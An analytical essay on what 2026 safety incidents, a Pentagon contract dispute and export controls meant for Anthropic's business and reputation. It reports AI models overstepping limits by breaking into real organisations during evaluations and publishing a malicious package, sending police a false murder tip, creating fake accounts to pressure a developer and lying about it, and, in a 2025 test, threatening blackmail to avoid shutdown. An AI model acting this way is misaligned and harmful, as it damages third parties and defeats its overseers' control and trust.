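On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 records of its own tests. On July 30, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations.

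In these tests, the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, meant that it did. One fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

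Anthropic ran the tests on machines with no access to its customers' data, so the failures affected third parties rather than its customers. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model behave as intended. On September 9, it withdrew that judgement and reported a fourth incident, from January. It now thought Claude had tended to explain away evidence that its targets were real and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. It found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done. In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured by the research model's decision to stop. When Anthropic reran the test from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so the stop may have been luck.

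Anthropic published both corrections even though they made it look worse. But the errors in its first account had favoured the company, perhaps because it published that account only six days after finding the incidents. It found the fourth incident only because it was assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation group, so its candour was partly due to the prospect of outside review.

### A false tip to the police

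On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a set of smaller cases, some on US government websites. In the case that made the news, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

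According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip to the police on July 18, but their system flagged it as spam and no homicide detective received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the tip and another nine days to report it, so the larger failure was in monitoring. It has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

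### What customers, investors and the press did

Journalists mostly did not single Anthropic out as a hypocrite. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) presented Anthropic's disclosure alongside OpenAI's as a problem with how labs secure their tests, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described a weakness across the industry. TechSpot was harsher, calling Anthropic's explanation "classic corpo-speak". Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) had perhaps the angriest headline, though the false tip did the least damage.

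Some analysts suspected that Anthropic's disclosure was a sales pitch. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Chirag Mehta jokingly paraphrasing the company's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." The joke has a point, because a model that breaks into real companies unaided shows capability, which is what most business customers pay for. An embarrassing leak of customers' data would not have demonstrated any such capability.

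Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the quarter of the July and September disclosures, and OpenRouter's users began spending more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in the week that Anthropic published its harsher verdict. A strong new OpenAI model explains that shift better than the incidents do. OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face by more sophisticated means, so customers alarmed by break-ins were unlikely to switch to OpenAI. No public figures separate customers who left Anthropic over the incidents from those who left over price or performance, and some large companies may have quietly postponed a purchase.

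Anthropic had no publicly traded shares until November 19, so there was no daily share price to fall. Investors valued it at $965 billion before the summer's incidents and at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November. They might have paid more if the incidents hadn't happened, but the incidents didn't stop them from buying.

### The same failure elsewhere, and a different one at xAI

CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* in August 2026, and the Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* in September. Google then had as many known victims as Anthropic had reported in July, though its brand depends much less on being careful. Comparing these companies should help show whether a safety failure costs more for a company known for safety, but Google and Meta are too big and varied for their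 share prices to be conclusive. Customer spending on each lab's models would be a better guide, after allowing for how serious each break-in was.

The legal consequences don't fit the prediction either. ABC News mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. That may simply be because OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, while Claude used access that somebody had left open.

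xAI offers a sharper contrast, since it has never sold itself as careful about misuse. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Investors and the US military were less troubled. On January 6, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, and six days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks. xAI had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, about a week after Grok praised Hitler on X.

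The people in the photographs weren't xAI's paying customers, so the company was in much the same position as the polluters that lost little beyond their legal penalties. Regulators can impose costs even when customers don't. Britain's Ofcom can fine an online service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Risks Count?*. But xAI's experience doesn't show what the same scandal would have cost Anthropic, because many of xAI's investors were betting on Elon Musk and xAI probably had fewer cautious corporate customers to lose.

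### Does a good name soften the blow?

A good reputation could make a safety failure more or less damaging. It raises expectations, which the failure then disappoints, but it also earns the company the benefit of the doubt. Suppose a careful lab has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year and a careless one has a 50% chance. A buyer is 90% sure that Anthropic is careful and 50% sure that a rival is. Each company then has an incident, and the buyer updates both beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

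| | Confidence before | Confidence after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 64% | 26 points |
| Rival | 50% | 17% | 33 points |

On these invented numbers, the trusted lab loses less trust than its rival. It would still lose more money if each point of trust were worth at least 30% more to it than to the rival. That is quite possible for a company that banks choose for its carefulness. The prospectus could therefore be right even if customers are more forgiving towards Anthropic than towards any other company.

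*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) offers some evidence that a good record protects a company's value. Ceccarelli and Wang studied US share prices around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made investors think harder about what could go wrong with AI. Over roughly two weeks, shares in companies with the worst environmental, social and governance ratings did about four percentage points worse than shares in those with the best, after allowing for how much each company stood to gain from AI. Ratings for privacy and data security mattered most. The weaker performance was concentrated in the worst-rated fifth of companies, and above that a better rating made little difference. This would fit a market in which suppliers must meet a minimum standard of safety. However, the study excluded technology companies, and it measured the reaction to a general scare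 rather than to failures at the companies themselves.

### What AI incidents do to share prices

Researchers usually measure the cost of an incident with an event study. As Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, explain, they first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market and its industry. They then compare the actual return on the day of the news with the return that this pattern predicts:

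abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return + c × industry return)

If Anthropic's shares fell 6% on a day when the formula predicted a 4% fall, the abnormal return would be −2%, a loss of about $35 billion for a $1.75 trillion company. The method works poorly in a period like the summer of 2026. When one lab's incident frightens investors about every lab, the industry's return falls too, and the formula counts part of that lab's loss as an industry-wide decline.

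*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) gives the most alarming estimate, an average short-term abnormal loss of 21%. The estimate covers five US firms, so one firm's very large loss could account for most of the average. The rest of the financial industry lost only 0.13% over three days.

Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk, according to a one-sentence summary by Allmendinger and colleagues. The summary does not include the number of incidents or the size of the difference. Investors may have allowed for the risk beforehand, or they may reward candour. Either would help Anthropic, whose prospectus warned of a very wide range of risks, including human extinction.

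A safety failure can also bring bad publicity without financial loss. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at the AI testing company Giskard, collects 68 publicly reported failures of chatbots and similar systems. It judges damage to reputation to be the main harm to the company using the system in almost 90% of cases, and financial loss to be the main harm in only two. In 69% of cases, the company changed nothing about how it ran the system. Because the collection includes only failures that became public, bad press was almost guaranteed, and much of the damage to reputation may not have led to any lost sales.

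One of the two exceptions was Google's Bard chatbot, which got a fact wrong in a promotional video and contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent, Alphabet. The error injured nobody, but investors probably took it as a sign that Google was behind in AI, a belief that hurts a technology company's value far more than the belief that its chatbot is rude.

### Why the most open company can look the worst

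Outsiders see only the incidents that somebody finds and publishes. If a careful lab reports all four of its incidents and a careless one reports two of its forty, the careful lab appears twice as dangerous. Anthropic eventually widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, which made it more likely to find embarrassing incidents.

Research can count against the company that publishes it even when no one was harmed. In April 2026 the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards added an entry titled *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), about a simulation that caused no real-world harm. Two months earlier, Axios covered a risk report in which Anthropic called the danger low but not negligible under the headline *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

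The pattern goes back at least to May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page safety report. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) describes a test with a fictional scenario in which the model often tried to avoid being shut down by threatening to expose an engineer's affair. In another test, it reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities. The founder of an AI monitoring start-up vowed never to give the model access to his computer, according to VentureBeat. A commentator for O'Reilly pointed out that researchers had reproduced this kind of behaviour in other companies' models, but Claude got the headlines. Fortune (2025) raised the concern that the backlash would discourage other labs from being as open. Google and OpenAI were already drawing criticism for publishing safety reports late or not at all.

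Anthropic's revenue nevertheless grew about twelvefold that year. Good coding models can evidently sell well despite a lot of bad press, so a lab that keeps quiet to protect its sales may be overestimating how much bad press would hurt them.

A voluntary disclosure should raise a buyer's trust in a company if careful labs disclose far more of their incidents than careless ones do. Take the same two kinds of lab as before, and suppose that careful labs find and publish 80% of their incidents and careless ones 5%. A careful lab is then more likely to publish an incident (10% × 80% = 8%) than a careless one is (50% × 5% = 2.5%), so a buyer who was 90% sure that Anthropic was careful should become about 97% sure. I doubt that many purchasing departments reason this way. The result also depends on the company volunteering the news, so it doesn't apply to a break-in that the victim discovers first.

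### Hide it or admit it

Let A be what a company loses by admitting an incident, D what it loses if it hides the incident and somebody finds out, and q the chance of that. Hiding pays if

q × D < A

If admitting a safety failure would cost a company $200 million and being caught hiding it would cost $1 billion, hiding it has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. A reputation for safety like Anthropic's raises both costs. It probably raises the cost of being caught proportionally more, because a cover-up would discredit every other claim the company makes that outsiders can't check. If so, Anthropic has more reason than its rivals to admit a failure.

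Anthropic's users have reacted badly to things it did quietly. Early in 2026, it faced a wave of complaints over unannounced changes to Claude Code that developers said made the tool worse, as Fortune (2026) notes in its account of the restriction hidden in Fable 5. Neither case shows how much an early announcement would have reduced the damage. All such evidence is also biased, because only failed cover-ups become known.

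Companies rarely volunteer much about AI incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents and found public responses to 48, counting those from developers, users of the system and anyone else. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents in their securities filings, though many incidents are too small to belong there.

The easiest way for a company to avoid choosing between disclosing a safety failure and hiding it is never to search its records for one. If the failure becomes public anyway, the company can truthfully say that it didn't know. The January break-in went unnoticed in Anthropic's files for seven months. The victims Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had noticed nothing, so without a search the incidents might never have been discovered.

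OpenAI's announcement made it harder for other labs to keep similar incidents hidden. They could now expect to be asked about them, and Irregular would soon know what had happened in its test environment. Semafor reported that on August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute published a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a developer into accepting malicious code, then lied about it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which would have exposed it to lawsuits if it had concealed something important to investors. By late July, it had strong commercial reasons to disclose. Its disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of its character, but it better supports the idea that commercial incentives can lead a company to admit safety failures.

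Going second was also less damaging for Anthropic, which could praise OpenAI for publishing and, in the same post, list the ways its own incidents were less serious. It urged other labs to do similar reviews, and acknowledgements from Meta and Google followed within weeks. If their reviews were a response to the first two, this is one of the better examples of the race to the top that Amodei hoped for, although OpenAI rather than Anthropic started it.

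## When the government is the threat: the Pentagon dispute and export controls

In early 2026, the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from a large part of its market because the company would not drop two safety restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Nobody accused Anthropic of a leak or a break-in. Unlike an ordinary customer, the government could also scare other customers away.

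### A contract with two exceptions

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

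Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its ordinary one, and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model might pick a target and launch a strike without a person deciding. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it relied on the contract.

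In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

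Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. This is partly about the customer's safety, since an unreliable weapon endangers the army that fires it. With surveillance, the risk was that the customer might harm other people. Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to.

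### The ultimatum

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email from December to March. Lin describes the emails as respectful. Meanwhile, both sides argued their case in public, and in January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI abuses by democracies.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from covered defence systems and contracts, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that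 Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

On the same day, Anthropic dropped an older pledge not to release a model without adequate safeguards (Euronews, 2026). But it still resisted Hegseth, and on February 26 Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft do business with the military, so Hegseth's ban, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from the cloud companies that rent it computers and resell Claude.

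The formal letter arrived on March 4 and was much narrower. The next day Amodei, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that it covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. A company that built fighter jets could still use Claude to write its marketing. Michael had signed a memo on March 2 calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning the letter arrived, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

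### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's central claim is that an elected government, not a supplier, decides how the military may use what it buys. Congress and the courts set the limits. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not Amodei. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". *Anthropic and the DoW* reports that another official, Jeremy Lewin, said the dispute was not about Anthropic or its particular conditions. On this view, good restrictions would be as objectionable as bad ones, because a private company would have chosen them.

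There is also the practical argument that a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had offered to allow exceptions to the restrictions if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of something critical "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

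Anthropic replied that it had never objected to any particular operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no complaint about this one. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But the offer of exceptions by phone suggests that the company had not thought hard enough about how a restriction works in a war.

The argument from democratic authority is strong, and a company that wants to limit a government's use of force should have to justify doing so without having been elected. But this argument supports the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere, which nobody in the dispute denied. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. *Anthropic and the DoW* calls ending the contract "perfectly legitimate" and finds no reason for the government to have gone further. To penalize Anthropic in its dealings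 with other companies, the government needed to show that Anthropic was dangerous as well as unhelpful.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Both laws use the phrase "supply chain risk" but define it differently.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
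|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do, besides sabotage | "subvert" a national security system | "manipulate" information technology |
| What the court reviewed | The designation, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
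| Final ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1, September 25 |

On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the designation before her, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. From then on, Anthropic could sell to almost everyone except the Pentagon and contractors doing Pentagon work.

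In August, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company was not a supply-chain risk under the law at issue. Michael had warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version, though they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining reason was that it didn't trust Anthropic, but Lin pointed out that officials had since discussed working with the company on its Mythos model in sensitive areas.

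Lin granted only part of what Anthropic sought. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under a separate statute. Two of the three judges had signalled this in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's worry that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". His majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found ample support for the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The argument about the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

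Both courts considered one of these refusals, which occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin saw no malice in it, noting that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas reasoned that malice was irrelevant because the Pentagon needed to know what Claude would do.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because Hegseth could have acted out of anger and still have had a statute broad enough to cover the exclusion. They do disagree about free speech. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had already considered and rejected that explanation. The two restrictions had been in force for two years without complaint, and officials first raised the idea of a supply-chain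 risk after the dispute became public. Her account fits the timing better, particularly since Michael was still negotiating when the letter went out.

The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. A victory could not have restored the status quo quickly by then, because the Pentagon had said in September that it no longer used Anthropic's products.

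Other suppliers have reason to watch the case. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association of technology companies, argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their own status. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training helps make a supplier a risk, a lab with military customers has a reason to do less of it, or at least to sign whatever contract the Pentagon offers.

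### The damage Anthropic swore to

In March, Anthropic's executives told the courts under oath how much the government's actions could cost the company. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, who thought the actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic's lawyer gave the judge a wider range, from hundreds of millions to billions. The upper estimates were comparable to the company's 2025 sales.

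Some of the harm had already begun. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying. According to LLMBase, a financial services customer paused a $15 million deal, and two other deals worth $80 million together now depended on the customers being allowed to cancel unilaterally. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*, a Bloomberg report of the first hearing, puts the paused deal at $50 million. One figure may be a mishearing, since "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike.

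The Bloomberg report adds a pharmaceutical company that asked to shorten its contract by ten months and a financial technology company that cut a $10 million contract in half. Lin mentions a partner that switched from Claude to a competing model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration.

If the $15 million figure is right, about $100 million was paused, cut or in doubt across the deals with published prices. The rest of the "multiple billions" was a forecast, and Anthropic had a reason to forecast a high number because it wanted urgent help from a judge. Still, the forecast was not absurd. Rao said he had allowed for how likely each customer was to take "a maximal reading" of the government's actions, and cautious customers had good reason to take one.

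A threat with weak legal support can do commercial damage before any court rules on it. Suppose a manufacturer earns $100 million a year in profit from the military and would lose $1 million a year by moving from Claude to the next-best model. It should drop Claude as soon as it sees more than a 1% chance that the government will enforce Hegseth's post as he wrote it and end its military business. Its lawyers might be almost certain that the post is illegal and still advise it to switch.

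It also explains why customers asked for cancellation rights. A bank that likes Claude can keep using it and still protect itself against the next announcement. The clause makes Anthropic's future revenue less secure even if the bank never cancels.

### Why the growth that followed proves little

Anthropic's revenue then rose by about 144% in one quarter. Government lawyers cited reports of this growth to argue that the company had suffered no real stigma. Judge Lin gave the argument little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the orders.

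Rao forecast what would happen if the orders stood. They stood for four weeks, so the later figures neither confirm nor refute the forecast. Anthropic's customers also knew during those weeks that a challenge was under way, and some may have waited for the outcome before doing anything expensive.

Demand was rising quickly regardless of the dispute, mainly because businesses wanted Claude for coding. Fast growth can hide a large loss of business. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, and its growth was 144%. If the dispute cost it $1 billion in revenue that quarter, growth would have been about 165% without the dispute, but an outsider would have seen only the 144%. The dispute could also have brought in new customers who hid the departure of old ones.

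Anthropic could evidently prosper without the Pentagon, since it grew even though the D.C. Circuit left the narrower exclusion in force throughout. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of what the company earned in the second quarter alone. Losing the contractors' Pentagon work would have cost more, since Anthropic expected the full ban to remove between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. But nothing that happened in 2026 shows that Anthropic would have prospered if Amazon or Google had had to choose between it and the military.

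### Supporters, investors and a rival

Anthropic's refusal won it admirers, including new users who briefly took Claude to the top of the US App Store. In the D.C. Circuit, 15 briefs from outside groups supported the company and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations. Many of them cared more about the government's methods than about autonomous weapons. Microsoft, for instance, which is a supplier and holds stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, warned the California court that suppliers would face large costs if they had to remove Anthropic's software.

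Investors were less united. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) appeared three days after the ban. Semafor reported that a lack of support from Anthropic's own investors had hampered its last attempts at a deal. 1789 Capital, a firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while a group of self-described values-led investors filed a brief supporting Anthropic. An investor with billions in a company mostly wants the dispute to end and may not much mind which side gives way.

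Within hours of the ban, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, which lacked the constraints Anthropic had sought. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He later apologised for the memo's tone and said that even OpenAI had since described its deal as confusing.

The deal won OpenAI a large customer that Anthropic had lost, but it annoyed some of OpenAI's users and staff. Some ChatGPT users moved to Claude in protest, and dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google wrote to the court in support of Anthropic, saying that current AI cannot "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". The backlash seems to have had little lasting effect on OpenAI's sales, given that the company gained on Anthropic in September.

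Because Anthropic was replaced so quickly, its refusal also achieved less for the people it was meant to protect. If one lab declines to help with mass surveillance and another accepts any lawful use on the same day, the first lab has avoided taking part but may have changed little else. The refusal did more if it made the public and Congress pay attention, and it certainly got the public's attention. It would have done much more if OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same two restrictions, because the Pentagon would then have had no better alternative.

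### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

In June the Commerce Department intervened with nearly the opposite complaint. Within days of the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it imposed export controls that blocked foreign access to both. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards, and that the order forced Anthropic to shut down its best systems.

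The controls lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted them on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began regaining access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

Why the government acted remains unclear. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, wrote that Commerce had never explained the controls, even to Anthropic, and noted that they followed the Pentagon's designation. Chow's account of weak safeguards could still be right, since officials often tell reporters things they leave out of formal notices. The worry is also plausible, because if officials can get around a safeguard, foreign intelligence services probably can too. But the government had just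 called Anthropic its enemy, so it can't easily persuade anyone that the controls were purely technical.

If the reported reason was the real one, Commerce thought Anthropic had not restricted Claude securely enough, whereas the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to restrict it less. Stronger safeguards could have satisfied Commerce, but they would not have resolved Hegseth's complaint, and some kinds could have made it worse.

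Anthropic has not published what the controls cost, but the shutdown took up about a tenth of the roughly six months when a new model sells best. The lasting harm may be to foreign customers' confidence. A German manufacturer that builds Claude into its products now knows that officials in Washington can remove the newest version at a few days' notice, and that its contract with Anthropic can't prevent this. Other American labs face the same problem, but only Anthropic's customers had seen it happen.

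### The charge of regulatory capture

The administration distrusted Anthropic before either dispute began. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, gets the rules written to suit itself. Sacks was alleging that Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of AI to win regulations that would hold back its competitors.

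Economists would recognise the idea. Safety rules often impose similar costs on every company, such as a legal team or a testing programme. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for these, but a start-up may not be able to. Anthropic would also gain from rules that forced its rivals to do what it already does. For example, a law requiring every lab to keep customers' data for a time would have ended the disadvantage that Anthropic's own retention rule created.

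Amodei answered the same month with a blog post rejecting what he called inaccurate claims. He argued that Anthropic agreed with the administration on much, citing views Vice President JD Vance had expressed. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no interest in crushing them, and that it had supported exempting smaller companies from California's AI safety law.

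The exemption is the strongest part of this reply, because a company that wanted rules to keep out newcomers would be unlikely to ask for them to be exempt. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its large rivals, because the exemption doesn't cover OpenAI or Google. But a company that sincerely believed AI was dangerous would also want to bind its large rivals, since they are building the most capable models. Anthropic would have reason to support the same laws out of self-interest or out of its stated beliefs, so its support can't show which is driving it.

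Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is somewhat better evidence of whether it was trying to capture its regulators. A company trying to do that would normally flatter them, but Anthropic kept quarrelling with the people who held power over it. In the leaked memo, Amodei complained that the administration disfavoured the company because it supported regulation and didn't support Trump. A more cynical strategist might have dropped the two restrictions, taken the contract and lobbied quietly for favourable rules. Still, Anthropic could have been hoping for a friendlier government later.

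The charge matters commercially even if it is false. If buyers believe it, they will treat every warning from Anthropic as advertising, and so discount the safety position that other buyers are paying for. Officials will look for ways to resist if they believe it. Anthropic warns investors of "political backlash" in its prospectus. By the time the company filed it, one department had barred Claude from its supply chain and another had taken Anthropic's newest models off the foreign market.

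### One stance, several audiences

An ordinary customer who dislikes a company's stance takes away its own business and nothing more. A government can take other customers' business as well. Let G be the yearly sales to the government that a company gives up by keeping a restriction, T the other sales that the government threatens, p the chance that the threat holds up, and W the sales that the restriction wins or preserves elsewhere. Measured by sales alone, keeping the restriction pays if

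W > G + p × T

For Anthropic, G was at most $100 million a year. T can be set at $3 billion, which is within the range its executives gave in sworn statements.

| Chance that the threat holds up (p) | Sales the restriction must win or preserve (W) |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0.1 billion |
| 10% | $0.4 billion |
| 50% | $1.6 billion |
| 100% | $3.1 billion |

If the government had only cancelled the contract, a modest gain in goodwill would have covered the loss. Once it threatened Anthropic's other customers, the restriction could cost 31 times as much to keep. The courts did much to keep the restriction affordable by bringing p down. They might not help a smaller lab in the same way, because it could run out of money or customers in the months before a judge rules.

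W is harder to estimate. It includes the consumers who took Anthropic's side, but a larger part may be the customers and staff who would have been disappointed if the company had given in. Anthropic told the court that abandoning the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and after weeks of press coverage a retreat would have been very visible. This makes the refusal less clear evidence of sincerity. Refusing was costly, and Anthropic did it two days after Hegseth had spelled out the threat, but giving in would have been costly too, because so much of the company's appeal depends on its standing firm.

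The stance also had limits that could disappoint people who had switched to Claude because Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon. Semafor reported that Claude was still helping the military plan attacks on Iran while the talks went on. In June an interviewer asked Amodei about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International has described as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people. He said Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been used in the strike, but that such a use would not have violated its two restrictions.

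Parts of the government responded differently to Anthropic's stance. The National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, weeks after Hegseth had declared the company a risk. The agency's job includes finding and closing holes in software, and Mythos was the best model for this work, so Anthropic regained part of a customer it had lost over its safety position.

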